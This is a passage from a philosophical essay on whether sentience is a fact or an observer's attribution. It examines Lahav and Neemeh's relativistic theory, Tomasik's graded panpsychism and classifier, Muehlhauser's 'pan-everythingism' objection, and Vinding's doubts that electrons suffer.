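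The first two steps of the proof are also open to question. To leave an observer unchanged in a world with our physics, a transformation must preserve both her state and the laws. Stoica shows that infinitely many transformations preserve the laws, but in the later paper he says only that there "seems" to be plenty of freedom to choose one that also preserves the observer's state. The second step treats all readings equally. If simpler readings had more weight, as Tomasik proposes, accurate memories might be typical. But Stoica rejects any rule for preferring some readings if the rule itself depends on a choice of axes, and a measure of simplicity that depends on a choice of language seems to have the same problem.

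If the proof succeeds, it refutes the claim that structure alone is enough for an observer. Stoica suggests that what structure lacks is the intrinsic nature of matter, which makes some structures sentient. Russellian panpsychists would welcome this, though most of them think that far more of the world is conscious. But the proof doesn't show that the addition to structure must involve experience. It would be enough to add that some quantities really are positions and others are not, which functionalists who look for consciousness in physical mechanisms already believe.

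## Whether sentience is a fact or something observers attribute

Whether a lobster is sentient could depend on observers even if what its nervous system computes does not. But people who say "it depends on who is looking" may mean any of three things:

- Disagreement: observers have different opinions about whether the lobster is sentient.
- Relativity: the lobster is sentient relative to some frames of reference and not relative to others, just as a seated passenger is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the platform.
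- Attribution: there are facts about what goes on inside the lobster, but whether this amounts to sentience is a question of how we classify it.

Observers certainly disagree, but this is harmless. People have disagreed about the age of the earth without the earth having several ages.

In *A Note on Relative Consciousness*, Eng (2021) models disagreement about consciousness with the formula C = b(I). C is one system's estimate of another's consciousness, I is the information the observer receives, and b is the observer's "schema", its way of modelling what it observes together with its prior assumptions. An observer with an unsuitable schema may estimate zero consciousness in a system that others rate highly, and one with a very simple schema may find some consciousness in everything. Eng concludes from this that there is no absolute consciousness, and that a reported level of consciousness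 is at least as informative about the observer as about the subject.

The formula does not support the conclusion that no consciousness is there apart from an observer. If a doctor judges a patient's temperature by touch, her estimate depends on how warm her own hand is, but the patient still has a temperature. Eng answers a similar objection by saying that it assumes an absolute consciousness in the subject. But the objection requires only that the formula leave open whether there is one, and it does. Eng also grants that another being's level of consciousness may have been there all along even if we failed to understand it, which is hard to reconcile with the conclusion.

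### Is consciousness relative in the way velocity is?

*A Relativistic Theory of Consciousness* (Lahav and Neemeh, 2022) gives a more developed argument for relativity. The theory covers every kind of consciousness, including sentience. It starts with Alice, who stands on a platform, and Bob, who passes her in a train at constant velocity. If the ride is smooth and Bob has no window, no experiment he does on board can show that he is moving. For example, a ball he throws straight up lands back in his hand. Alice says Bob is moving and Bob says Alice is, and both are right, because velocity is always relative to something.

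Lahav and Neemeh claim that whether someone has an experience depends on the frame of reference, and that no frame is privileged. When Bob examines Alice's brain, he finds firing neurons, while Alice finds that she is happy. On this view, Alice has the experience relative to herself and lacks it relative to Bob. Dualists instead infer that her happiness is private and non-physical, and illusionists infer that its felt quality is an illusion. Lahav and Neemeh think the two sides are like two people arguing about who is really moving.

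Their argument also involves an AI with the same memories, representations and inner dynamics as Alice. They suppose at first that it is a zombie. It still makes what Chalmers calls phenomenal judgements, which are mental representations about experience, such as "I am tasting something sweet". In outline:

1. Consciousness has some physical explanation, in a sense of "physical" broad enough to include things that physicists have not yet discovered.
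2. If two observers get the same results from all their measurements, the same physical laws hold in both of their frames of reference.
3. Alice and the AI get the same results, because they make the same reports and the same phenomenal judgements.
4. Therefore, the laws that give Alice experiences give the AI experiences too, and it is not a zombie.

Lahav and Neemeh identify an experience with a phenomenal judgement, as registered by the system that uses it. Bob's brain has learned to represent things differently from Alice's, so he can't use her representations directly. He can only observe them through his senses, and to him they look like patterns of neural activity.

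Premise 3 is the weak point. If Alice's experiences are among the things she measures, a zombie would lack some of her results, and the two would not agree on everything. If her experiences are not among them, the agreement shows only that the two share reports and judgements, which people who think zombies are possible already accept. Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that zombies are inconsistent with the actual laws of nature. Chalmers could accept that, since he believes zombies are logically possible but already thinks a silicon duplicate of a working brain would be conscious. Lahav and Neemeh go further, claiming that no possible world contains both consciousness and zombies, because any world with zombies would lack the relativity principle and therefore all consciousness. But dualists can deny that the principle must apply to experiences in every possible world.

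The analogy with velocity has a more serious problem. Physicists can convert one observer's measurements into another's by an exact rule. At everyday speeds, they subtract the second observer's velocity from the object's. If a train travels at 30 metres per second and a passenger walking forward moves at 31 metres per second, both relative to the platform, she moves at 1 metre per second relative to the train. Einstein's theory uses a more complicated rule near the speed of light, but it too requires only the measurements made in one frame and the relative velocity of the two frames.

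Under Lahav and Neemeh's rule for consciousness, a system experiences a state if the state is one of the representations the system uses to make phenomenal judgements and is located in that system. Otherwise, the system can perceive the state only through its senses. So Alice feels her happiness, while Bob sees neurons firing. The location condition matters for exact duplicates. Alice and the AI use the same representations, but each sees the other's as physical activity because they are in different places.

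This rule specifies the route by which a system accesses a state, but not what the resulting experience is. If Alice and Bob both look at an apple, we get from her experience to his by treating the apple as input to Bob's cognitive system and finding the output. Lahav and Neemeh acknowledge that they lack accurate equations for any cognitive system. Even with such equations, we would need a complete description of Bob, whereas a physicist needs only the speed of Bob's train.

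Lahav and Neemeh come closer to a real conversion rule when they suggest that experiences and brain activity share a structure. When you hear a melody, the previous note lingers in your awareness while you anticipate the next one. They expect neuroscientists to find brain activity with the same structure. If neuroscientists did, we could infer some features of an experience from a brain scan. But that would connect two descriptions of one person's experience, and wouldn't show that she has the experience only relative to some observers.

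Kromer (2026), in *Evaluating the biological relevance of the relativistic theory of consciousness*, calls the theory a purely formal analogy. For Bob to enter Alice's frame of reference, someone would have to read out her neural activity and build it into his brain, where his own memories might change the resulting experience. Kromer sees no prospect of doing this. But a practical obstacle does not refute the theory. Physicists know what someone travelling at nearly the speed of light would measure, even though nobody can travel that fast, because they have an equation for it. The theory of consciousness lacks a comparable equation.

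It is also doubtful that Bob measures an absence of experience in Alice. Alice measures a velocity for Bob from the platform, but when Bob looks at a scan and sees no happiness, he has only failed to observe it. Lahav and Neemeh describe a case with a single observer, in which Alice looks at a picture of her own brain activity as she reports seeing an apple. She doesn't recognise the pattern as her experience of the apple. She has the experience and is looking at it in a way that doesn't reveal it, so it would be odd to conclude that she also lacks it.

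Besides, some things in relativity are the same for all observers. Observers in relative motion disagree about how long a journey took, but they all agree on how much time passed on the traveller's own watch. Whether Alice feels happy from her own point of view also seems not to depend on the observer. Bob can't feel her happiness, but if he accepts the argument about the AI, he should conclude that she feels it. The theory therefore makes access to experience relative, but under it the same systems have experiences for every observer, namely those that make phenomenal judgements. Lahav and Neemeh leave open what a system needs in order to qualify, so we can't yet use their theory to determine whether lobsters have experiences.

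### Building a sentience classifier

Tomasik argues that sentience is something observers attribute. As a type-A physicalist, he recognises no facts about experience beyond the physical ones, so he regards words such as "joy" and "pain" as labels we put on physical processes. Because physics doesn't determine where these labels stop applying, deciding which systems are sentient requires choosing a rule for applying them.

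Tomasik calls such a rule a sentience classifier. It takes a description of a physical system, such as a pilot's brain during one minute or an aphid crawling on a lettuce leaf, and returns a list of emotions and a number for how good or bad they are. For your brain at an especially joyful moment, it might return "joy" and +100. He thinks we all have a rough classifier in our heads, and that a more explicit one would be easier to examine and less biased towards beings like us.

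We could build a classifier to score experiences using general principles, examples or both. Suppose a woman decides that a minute of drowning has a value of −50 and a minute of burning alive −400. She looks for the features of brain activity that go with these scores and uses them to score other experiences. If the classifier then gives a very bad score to a way of dying that she had thought mild, she may change her mind about how bad it is.

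The results also depend on which features she compares and how closely they must match. The table shows roughly what would count as sentient if one human being were the only example. Its last two rows use Block's distinction between "chauvinist" functionalists, who accept only certain kinds of input and output, and "liberal" functionalists, who accept any.

| What we compare | Strict matching | Loose matching |
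|---|---|---|
| Physical traits | That person, in the recorded states | Any creature with the same type of nerve activity |
| Functions, with biological inputs and outputs | That person, and perhaps versions with artificial parts inside | Many animals |
| Functions, with any inputs and outputs | Also a complete digital copy of that person | People, animals, computer programs and perhaps very simple physical processes |

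Strict matching with so few examples would exclude other people, so in practice we have to choose how loosely to match. Tomasik prefers loose matching of functions with any inputs and outputs. He discussed this with Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *A conversation with Brian Tomasik* (2016). They agreed that consciousness is physical and functional and that no sharp line separates conscious systems from the rest. But Muehlhauser thinks a system counts only if it has certain features that interact in the right way. For example, he would not care about a giant table of stored responses that behaved like a human, however many steps it took to look up each response. Tomasik thinks every relevant feature counts for something by itself, so he concludes that everything is sentient to some degree.

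If sentience is something observers attribute, the two men could know every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is sentient. Reducing Suffering's *Dissolving confusion about consciousness* compares asking whether a digital mind is really conscious to asking whether a rock that people eat on is really a table. Once we know the rock's shape and height and what people do with it, all that is left is to decide how to use the word "table".

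### Attributions that make predictions

Dennett's "intentional stance" is a more constrained way of attributing minds. Someone who takes this stance towards a system treats it as having beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what is rational given them. A good chess player can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, though nobody can predict the move by tracing currents through the circuits. Dennett held that a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way has beliefs and desires in the fullest sense that anything does.

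Dennett's 1991 paper *Real Patterns* argues that beliefs are real patterns in behaviour, not mere projections by an observer. A pattern is real, on this account, if the data can be described in a way that is shorter than listing every detail. The pattern exists whether or not anyone chooses to look for it or finds it. Dennett accepted that two observers might find different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that no further fact would then show which observer was right.

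Tomasik uses a similar test to dismiss contrived interpretations. If a functional model of a dog's brain shows that thirst signals are active, we can predict that the dog will soon look for its water bowl. Someone could also choose a mapping on which the molecules in a wall carry out the thirsty dog's thoughts. But as Reducing Suffering points out, this mapping doesn't help us predict where any molecule will go next.

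Prediction is a good test for beliefs, desires, and thirst understood as a cause of drinking, but it is less clearly a test for feelings. The chess player can predict the program's moves equally well whether or not it feels anything when it loses its queen. A type-A physicalist can answer that feelings also consist in functions, so a model that captured enough of those functions would leave nothing out. But that answer depends on type-A physicalism, which successful prediction doesn't establish.

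We also cannot get the numbers in Tomasik's classifier from prediction alone. We can compare the scores for human experiences with what people report and with the trades they are willing to make, such as a longer mild pain for a shorter severe one. Animals cannot report anything, so Tomasik suggests using their behaviour instead. For very simple or alien minds, he says we might just have to trust that a classifier trained on familiar cases still works, and adjust its results by hand.

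### Does pain wait for an observer?

The view that sentience is something observers attribute seems to conflict with the obvious fact that pain hurts whatever anyone else thinks. Magnus Vinding's essay *Consciousness Realism* uses the example of torture to argue that an observer's interpretation doesn't change what the victim feels. On this view, the victim's experience is as independent of observers as physical pressure is.

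A newborn baby can be in pain without having any concept of pain, so it isn't enough to reply that the victim is also an observer and attributes pain to herself. Tomasik has a better reply: the processes in the baby's brain occur whether or not anyone classifies them. We choose only how far the word "pain" extends beyond clear cases like this one. Similarly, geographers decide how high a hill must be to count as a mountain, but the land is there whether or not they classify it.

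The reply defeats the objection if pain is nothing more than those processes. Vinding's readers may feel that the reply leaves out the pain itself, but that objection applies to type-A physicalism in general, and treating sentience as something observers attribute does not strengthen it. Tomasik does not want to set such intuitions aside completely, and in Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* he recommends combining his view with more intuitive ways of understanding consciousness, so that its moral applications "stay on the right track".

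Another objection is that the observer must already have a mind. If a being is sentient only when an observer attributes sentience to it, and only sentient beings can attribute anything, then there could never have been a first sentient being, because it would have needed an earlier sentient observer.

Lahav and Neemeh avoid this regress by defining measurement and observers physically. They count any interaction that produces a result as a measurement, even one between an electron and a proton, and define an observer as a physical system that represents and processes its inputs. A system can therefore measure its own states without anyone else having a mind first.

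A defender of attribution can deny that attributing requires sentience. A spam filter sorts messages without feeling anything, and a brain might sort animals into those that suffer and those that don't in the same way. A critic could reply that the filter only counts as sorting under an interpretation, which again requires an interpreter. But Tomasik thinks physical processes are real whatever we call them. The filter's circuits would work the same way even if nobody described this as sorting, so an interpreter is needed only for the description.

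Our descriptions can also be true of times before we existed. Dinosaurs weighed several tonnes before anyone had defined the tonne. Likewise, the first animals that suffered fit our concept of suffering, although no animal had yet formed it. The regress would refute the view that attributing sentience to a creature makes it sentient, but Tomasik's argument doesn't require that view.

### Can people who disagree settle anything?

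Michael Edward Johnson's *Against Functionalism* (2017) criticised the Foundational Research Institute, which Tomasik co-founded to study how to reduce suffering. Johnson, who worked at the Qualia Research Institute, argues that functionalists like Tomasik can't define suffering in a way that would settle disagreements. Tomasik thinks that animals suffer a great deal, while Eliezer Yudkowsky, who also believes that consciousness is computation, is confident that animals are not conscious because they lack higher-order reasoning. If there is no fact about what suffering is, Johnson sees no way for them to agree, and agreement about artificial minds would be even harder to reach.

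Johnson also thinks that two of Tomasik's views conflict. Tomasik denies that suffering has an objective definition, but he hopes that neuroscience and reflection will lead people towards better views about it. Johnson asks what could make people's views converge if there is no truth to converge on. Tomasik answers that one definition can be better than another if it fits better with our empathy, our principles against discrimination and what we know about cognition. He says we judge definitions of justice the same way.

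That answer explains how people could come to agree. English speakers mostly agree on how to spell "people", although no spelling was correct before they settled on one. But agreeing in this way isn't discovering a fact, and if a group with different feelings of empathy settled on a different definition, Tomasik couldn't say it had made a factual mistake.

Johnson also published the essay as *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, and several people from the institute replied in the online discussion. Kaj Sotala, who worked there, doubted that suffering is impossible to define objectively. He saw no conflict between functionalism and objective criteria, because a precise enough theory of the function of suffering would supply them. Johnson answered that we can explain something precisely only if it is a precise thing. This seems too strong, since biologists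 can explain digestion in detail although nothing marks the exact moment when it begins. But Sotala was defending functionalism in general, not Tomasik's version of it, and nobody yet has the theory he describes.

Others argued that Johnson asks for too much. One participant pointed out that panpsychism, dualism and physicalism don't tell us which beings are conscious either, and that most of the work is empirical. Another said that a theory that gives clear answers is no improvement if the answers are wrong. Johnson proposes that each experience corresponds to a mathematical object, and that the more symmetrical the object is, the more pleasant the experience. This would settle many disagreements, but only among people who had reason to believe it.

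Johnson's last worry is that three beliefs could together justify anything: that suffering is what is bad, that eliminating it is extremely important, and that each of us must define it for ourselves. When another participant suggested that Tomasik's view of consciousness explains why he is so certain of his values, Tomasik answered that his concern for extreme suffering comes from a visceral sense of how terrible it is, and that he would keep it even if consciousness were real in the sense he denies. He has also argued that if consciousness were something concrete, we would still have to choose to care about it. Both points are reasonable, but they explain why he gives priority to suffering and don't answer Johnson's question about what would stop someone from defining it to suit himself.

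The main charge is easier to judge if we divide the dispute about animals into two questions. The first is whether pigs can think about their own thoughts, which scientists can study whether sentience is a fact or something observers attribute. The second is whether a being needs that ability in order to suffer. Johnson is right that if sentience is attributed, only our existing concept could make one answer to the second question true and the other false, and that concept may not decide it. A realist believes there is a true answer, but we may have no evidence that could reveal it, as Block argued about Commander Data. Realism would give Tomasik and Yudkowsky a reason to keep looking for the answer, though it has not yet given them a way to find it.

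Open Philanthropy records that Tomasik and Muehlhauser considered following an agreed procedure, such as learning many more relevant facts, and observing which way their intuitions moved. If both moved in the same direction, that would be a small amount of evidence about what each would think after ideal reflection. The procedure would not help if their intuitions moved apart.

### Does "no deep fact" mean that anything goes?

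*Consciousness Semanticism* (Anthis, 2022) defends an eliminativist theory of consciousness. A 2022 blog post with the same title describes the comparison Anthis draws with biology. Biologists study replication, metabolism and how organisms keep their internal conditions stable without needing a deep fact about life, and they mostly leave philosophers to decide whether a virus is alive. The post adds a similar point from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who thinks consciousness is more like life than like temperature, which we can measure with a single number.

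Although there is no deep fact about life, a galloping horse is alive, and anyone who called it lifeless would either be wrong about the horse or be using the word in a new sense. Similarly, people may disagree about whether a flat rock is a table, but a cloud is not one. Ordinary usage fixes the clear instances of words like "alive" and "table", and ordinary facts determine which things resemble those instances. If sentience is like this, a person on fire is in pain as definitely as a horse is alive, and anyone who denies it is mistaken.

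Consistency rules out further choices. If a farmer says that pigs do not suffer because they cannot talk, he has to say the same of babies. He can look for another criterion that separates the two, but whether pigs meet it is a matter of fact, and they may turn out to meet it.

We can draw the boundary of "table" wherever it suits our purposes, and leaving out the flat rock harms nobody. But we want a concept of sentience mainly so that we can treat other beings well for their own sake, and whether a being has interests of its own is the very point in dispute. A definition chosen for convenience might therefore leave out a creature that suffers. Type-A physicalists can reply that this worry presupposes the extra fact they deny. Still, anyone who is not certain of type-A physicalism has a reason to be more careful in defining "sentient" than in defining "table".

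Usage, facts and consistency also constrain our judgments much less when a system is very unlike us. In a discussion under Johnson's essay, Tomasik imagined two agents that choose to stay indoors. One is enjoying a party. The other is cold and miserable but stays in because it is even colder outside. Almost everyone would say that the first is doing well and the second badly. Now suppose a simple learning program makes the same choices, guided by numerical rewards. We could make all the rewards positive, or all negative, without changing what it does, as long as staying in still scores higher than going out. Tomasik knows of no principled and widely acceptable way to decide whether such a program is doing well or badly. If he is right that there is no deeper fact, we cannot settle the question by studying the program further, and calling its states mildly unpleasant is no more mistaken than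 calling them mildly pleasant.

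## The argument that everything resembles a sentient being to some degree

Tomasik regards "sentient" as a label that observers apply, so he has to decide how far to extend it. He extends it to everything. The argument in Tomasik's *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness* (2014) runs roughly as follows:

1. The word "conscious" names a cluster of features, such as learning from rewards and monitoring one's own thoughts.
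2. A system is conscious to the degree that it fits this cluster, and it fits better the closer it is to the cluster's centre.
3. No physical system is infinitely far from the centre.
4. Therefore, every physical system is conscious to a degree above zero.

"Close" here means similar. An estate agent might compare houses by size, age and price, treating each as a dimension of a space where similar houses lie near each other. The centre of a cluster is its most typical point. Any two houses differ by a finite amount in each respect, so no house is infinitely unlike another.

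In Reducing Suffering's *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics*, Tomasik applies the same reasoning to "suffering" and "happiness", since these words also lack a clear cut-off. The conclusion therefore covers sentience as well as consciousness.

Tomasik allows a possible exception for concepts that match a basic division in nature, such as the one between matter and antimatter. An ordinary electron is not even slightly antimatter. Premise 1 implies that consciousness is not like this, but type-A physicalism doesn't guarantee that premise, because a type-A physicalist could expect scientists to find a very clean distinction in the brain that nearly everyone would accept as the boundary of consciousness. Tomasik acknowledged this in a 2022 comment on Muehlhauser's *Hi, I'm Luke Muehlhauser. AMA about Open Philanthropy's new report on consciousness* (2017), an online question-and-answer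 session.

### Why Tomasik distrusts our intuitions

Tomasik sees no natural point at which to stop calling things sentient. Global workspace theorists distinguish information that the brain broadcasts widely from information that stays local, but this is a difference of degree, and he expects the same of any other proposed boundary. He compares the reflex that pulls a hand from a hot stove with two protons that repel each other. The reflex is far more complex, but "if a certain condition holds, withdraw" describes both.

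Most people would say neither the reflex nor the repulsion is conscious. But if the heat also affected many other processes in the brain, the event would become famous in Dennett's sense, and we would call it conscious. Tomasik asks what we should say if the repulsion of the protons likewise affected many neighbouring systems and left lasting traces.

Continuity alone does not show that protons are conscious, because it is equally compatible with Schwitzgebel's borderline cases. Baldness has borderline cases too, but a man with a full head of hair is not slightly bald. To get from continuity to conscious electrons, Tomasik also needs a claim about how the concept of consciousness fits systems less well as they become less similar to clear cases.

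His other supporting argument is a thought experiment. Suppose you described to an ordinary person everything that happens in your brain, down to the firing of each neuron, but avoided words such as "vision" and "feeling". They would probably conclude you were describing an unconscious machine. Tomasik infers that something is badly wrong with our ordinary idea of consciousness, because we cannot use it to predict even our own consciousness. People who insist that insects merely react automatically usually cannot say what in their own brains makes the difference.

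This is a good reason to distrust the feeling that simple systems cannot be conscious, but not a reason to believe that they are conscious. Similarly, if someone misses a broken arm on one X-ray, we should not rely on him when he says that another X-ray is normal, but his mistake does not show that every arm is broken.

Dreamless sleep seems to show that even a complex physical system can lack consciousness. Tomasik replies that a sleeper may be conscious to an extremely low degree, or conscious but unable to remember it, or that parts of her brain may be conscious in ways she cannot access. He has no data on the memory suggestion and calls it perhaps unlikely. But his argument doesn't depend on any hidden experience, since by premise 2 a sleeping brain counts as somewhat conscious just because it resembles a waking one.

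### A panpsychism that adds nothing to matter

Tomasik calls his view a kind of panpsychism, but he rejects the Russellian claim that matter has an intrinsic nature beyond what it does. He argues that a full description of matter's behaviour would already include such a nature if it affected that behaviour, and that the nature would explain nothing if it had no effects. He admits that a similar argument might undermine the idea that a physical world exists, rather than just a mathematical structure, and says this confuses him more than consciousness does.

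Because he adds no new property to matter, he largely avoids the combination problem. He compares the whole person directly with the cluster, rather than building her experience out of the experiences of her particles. The word "conscious" fits her brain well because of what the brain does as a whole, and it fits each part of the brain to some other degree because of what that part does.

For the same reason, he attributes much less to simple things than the word "panpsychism" might suggest. He once caught some flies in a plastic bag to carry them outside, and wondered whether this was what it felt like to be a proton pump, a protein that moves particles across a membrane. He decided it was not, because a pump has nothing that corresponds to seeing the flies, making an effort or understanding the task.

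According to The Brains Blog's *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe*, most panpsychists regard consciousness as strictly fundamental, not as a pattern with fuzzy borders like "being a good listener". If they are right, consciousness is one of Tomasik's exceptions, like antimatter, and his premise 1 is false. The two arguments for panpsychism don't support each other, because each depends on a claim about consciousness that the other denies.

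### Furniture, sea slugs and electrons

Tomasik defended the argument in his 2016 conversation with Muehlhauser. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, the two agreed that what counts as conscious is no more sharply defined than what counts as "face recognition software". Both also thought that consciousness varies along many dimensions, and that how much they cared about a conscious system would depend on where it fell on each of those dimensions.

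They disagreed about whether a thing can fail to fit a concept at all. Tomasik thought that everything fits every concept at least slightly, so an electron is very slightly alive. He suggested illustrative figures: a human might fit "conscious" to 99 per cent and "nonconscious" to 1 per cent, an electron might fit "conscious" to about 0.01 per cent, and a turtle might fit "mammal" to 0.1 per cent.

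These percentages are degrees of fit, not probabilities. Muehlhauser was expressing uncertainty when he put the probability that fruit flies are conscious at 10 per cent, but someone who knew everything about electrons could still give them a fit of 0.01 per cent.

Muehlhauser objected that we don't use other concepts this way. "Furniture" has fuzzy borders, but an electron is so far outside them that he would deny it is furniture even to a very small degree. He also imagined telling someone who loves contemporary Ukrainian brutalist architecture that sea slugs are an example of it "at least a little bit". That would be strange, and it would be stranger still to conclude that she should feel some affection for sea slugs. By the same reasoning, someone who cares about conscious beings need not care about electrons. He concluded that Tomasik's panpsychism is an uninformative special case of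 "pan-everythingism about everything".

Muehlhauser assumes in his *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* that consciousness has fuzzy boundaries, both between individuals and within a single mind, and he repeats the charge of pan-everythingism in a footnote.

Tomasik accepts the description, at least for broad concepts such as consciousness, suffering, life and beauty. He points out that rocks absorb and release energy, shrink with age as they weather, and "reproduce" when they split. He says that if he valued life for its own sake, he would probably regard every part of the physical world as slightly alive.

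This makes his position consistent, but it also means he accepts much of Muehlhauser's objection. If an electron fits "conscious", "furniture" and "beautiful" for the same general reason, we learn nothing special about it from the fact that it fits "conscious", though we could learn something from how well it fits.

Tomasik replied that even a very slight fit with a concept can matter to an agent trying to maximise something. He agreed that in ordinary conversation we call things by the nearest concept. But a machine built to maximise the number of tables would have to decide how far an electron counts as a table. If it had to choose between one table and a large enough number of electrons, it might choose the electrons. An agent maximising Ukrainian brutalism might likewise choose sea slugs if there were enough of them.

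This shows that how we treat remote cases can make a difference, but it doesn't show how we ought to treat them. The machine needs a rule for electrons, but that rule could be that an electron is not a table at all.

### Three ways to measure fit

In the conversation, Tomasik took fit to be the inverse of a thing's distance from the centre of the concept. Other rules are possible. Let d be the distance, on a scale where something at distance 1 fits half as well as a perfect example:

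- Inverse distance: fit = 1/(1 + d). (Without the added 1, fit would become infinite at the centre.)
- Exponential decline: fit = 2⁻ᵈ, so each further unit of distance halves the fit.
- Cut-off: fit = 1 − d/2 up to a distance of 2, and zero beyond that.

The distances in the table are invented. Those for the person and the electron were chosen so that the inverse rule gives Tomasik's figures of 99 per cent for the person and 0.01 per cent for the electron.

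| System | Distance | Inverse distance | Exponential decline | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| Mouse | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Snail | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Thermostat | 99 | 0.01 | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0 |
| Electron | 9,999 | 0.0001 | about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ | 0 |

The three rules nearly agree about people, mice and snails, the sort of cases from which we learn to use the word, but they disagree completely about electrons. Every distance in the table is finite, so premise 3 is true whichever rule we choose. Under the cut-off rule, Tomasik's premises are all true but his conclusion is false. He needs the further premise that any finite distance leaves some fit, which Muehlhauser denies.

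The choice of rule also determines what the table-making machine would do, assuming electrons are as far from tables as the last row puts them from conscious beings. Under the inverse rule, 10,000 electrons count for as much as one perfect table. Under the exponential rule, the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe count for about 10⁻²⁹³⁰ of a table, though a large enough number of electrons would still outweigh one table. Under the cut-off rule, no number of electrons would outweigh a table.

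Tomasik might object that a cut-off conflicts with the continuity of nature. He holds that because the underlying physics has no fundamental breaks, our valuations should have none either, although they can fall very steeply. But under the cut-off rule, fit falls steadily to zero at distance 2 and stays there, so there is no jump. The exact point where it reaches zero is arbitrary, but so are the rates of decline under the other two rules, and Muehlhauser can say that the cut-off point is itself vague.

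Tomasik's and Muehlhauser's views may therefore differ less than they seem to. Tomasik cares far more about insects than about plants, and in Reducing Suffering's *Bacteria, Plants, and Graded Sentience* he gives plants a very tiny moral weight and bacteria much less. Open Philanthropy reports that if his weights fell steeply enough as complexity decreased, and he rounded the smallest to zero, his views about particular cases might resemble Muehlhauser's.

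### What a system with none of the features would score

Oddly, measuring fit by distance alone also makes a system with none of the features of consciousness count as partly conscious. Suppose that consciousness involves ten features, each scored from 0 to 1, and that a perfect example scores 1 on all ten. A system that scores 0 on all ten is √10, or about 3.16, units away from the perfect example. The inverse rule converts this distance into a fit of about 0.24, so the system counts as 24 per cent conscious. A different scale could make the number smaller but never zero.

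We could avoid this by averaging the scores, so that a system with none of the features gets zero. Tomasik would then need facts about things like electrons, rather than a measure of distance, to show that everything has at least one of the features to some extent. He does argue for this. For example, he describes a metal ball that moves in response to forces from several directions as taking in inputs, integrating them and acting on them. But if we describe the features so loosely that a ball has them, we learn very little from finding them in a system.

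Muehlhauser's requirement that certain features interact in the right way is closer to multiplying the scores than to averaging them. If an essential feature is missing, the product is zero however high the other scores are. On both methods, consciousness has many features and no sharp boundary, but only averaging gives a system credit for having one feature by itself.

More practical measures depend on similar choices. Tomasik suggested the number of neurons, or its square root, as one rough way to compare insects with humans. A garden snail has 60,000 neurons and a human has 86 billion, so the snail scores about 1/1,400,000 of the human score by number, but about 1/1,200 by square root. An electron has no neurons, so it scores zero on both measures. Tomasik would not conclude from this that it isn't conscious, because he regards neurons as only one way to transmit information.

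### Choosing a rule by what we care about

Someone might object that a car can drive, but its steering wheel does not have a small amount of "drive"-ness. Tomasik calls this a valid point and accepts that it may be a reason to attribute less consciousness to simple physical processes. He would define consciousness so that a process is conscious to whatever degree we feel moral concern about it. If driving mattered morally, we would first decide how much a steering wheel matters by itself, and then say that it drives to that degree.

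This answers the question of which rule to use, but it greatly weakens the similarity argument. If our concern for electrons determines how conscious we call them, we cannot cite their consciousness as a reason for that concern. Someone who feels nothing for electrons can set the electrons' fit at zero without making a mistake. Muehlhauser declines to define consciousness as the processes he morally cares about, partly because such a definition mixes scientific explanation with moral judgement.

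Tomasik could instead appeal to the similarities themselves. He reports feeling a little empathy for a water droplet once he notices that, like him, it takes in influences from its surroundings and responds to them. But others may notice the same similarities and feel no empathy.

It is also unclear whether resembling a conscious being amounts to being slightly conscious. A waxwork resembles a person without being even slightly a person. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Boundaries of Consideration*, distinguishes a version of felt experience from something "a bit like" it, and expects better vocabulary to replace this imperfect way of putting the question. He tends to think that what is conspicuous in three evolutionary lines of animals exists in fainter but real forms in other groups. This is a claim about faint experience, and resemblance alone doesn't establish that such experience is present.

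A type-A physicalist can reply that being conscious is just resembling the clear cases in the right ways. But the resemblance must still be close enough, just as the flat rock that people eat on counts as a table only if it is enough like ordinary tables. Tomasik's argument requires only some resemblance, however slight.

### Does anything very simple suffer?

In *Reasons to doubt that suffering is ontologically prevalent*, Vinding accepts that we cannot rule out suffering in bacteria or electrons, but thinks we have strong reasons to doubt it. One reason is that some people with rare genetic conditions seem never to feel pain or to suffer. Their brains are full of electrons, living cells and electrical signals, so none of these can be enough by itself to produce suffering. Anyone who is free of suffering for a moment provides similar evidence.

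Such a brain might contain suffering that its owner cannot access. Vinding answers that the processes the owner can access also involve countless particles and signals, and she finds no suffering there. This is a good answer to panpsychists who think a person's experience is made up of her particles' experiences, because if the particles suffered, we would expect her to feel some sign of it. It is a weaker answer to Tomasik, who assesses the person and each of her electrons separately. She can tell us how she feels as a whole, but not whether an electron in her brain fits "suffering" to a degree of 0.01 per cent.

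Vinding also argues from biology. In animals, suffering depends on particular genes and intricate neural structures. If it could occur in almost anything, we would expect it to accompany a much wider range of processes. Vinding compares suffering with the desire to go to a Taylor Swift concert to share it with one's Instagram followers. Nobody is agnostic about whether electrons have this desire, because we know how much thought and culture it requires. Vinding admits that suffering is a far broader category, but argues that what we know about its complexity should still make us more doubtful that electrons suffer.

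Tomasik's own account of pain supports this. He expects agony to include operations such as classifying a stimulus as bad, reacting against it, learning to avoid it, attending to its source, forming unpleasant memories and trying to escape even when that means giving up other things. When one electron repels another, at most one of these operations occurs, and only if any repulsion counts as reacting against something. Tomasik is also unsure whether repulsion differs morally from attraction, and suggests that any net force on a particle might count as dissatisfaction. It could equally count as satisfaction. The comparison therefore gives no more reason to attribute suffering to electrons than pleasure.

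He can reply that scientists discover only the mechanisms of pain, and that we decide how many of them must be present for us to call something "suffering". But Vinding's evidence is still relevant to that decision, because the more intricate the mechanisms behind the clear cases turn out to be, the less electrons resemble those cases.

These arguments leave open whether simple things have experiences that are neither good nor bad. Vinding suggests elsewhere that the simplest physical states might have some extremely crude phenomenal character without being minds, just as a very short, faint sound is not a song. But a category can have fuzzy boundaries without including everything. The visible spectrum shades from red to blue with no exact point where red ends, yet we can still clearly tell red from blue. Vinding thinks the range of physical states that involve suffering is also fuzzy at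 the edges, and that states far outside it involve no suffering.

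## Whether universal sentience would change what we ought to do

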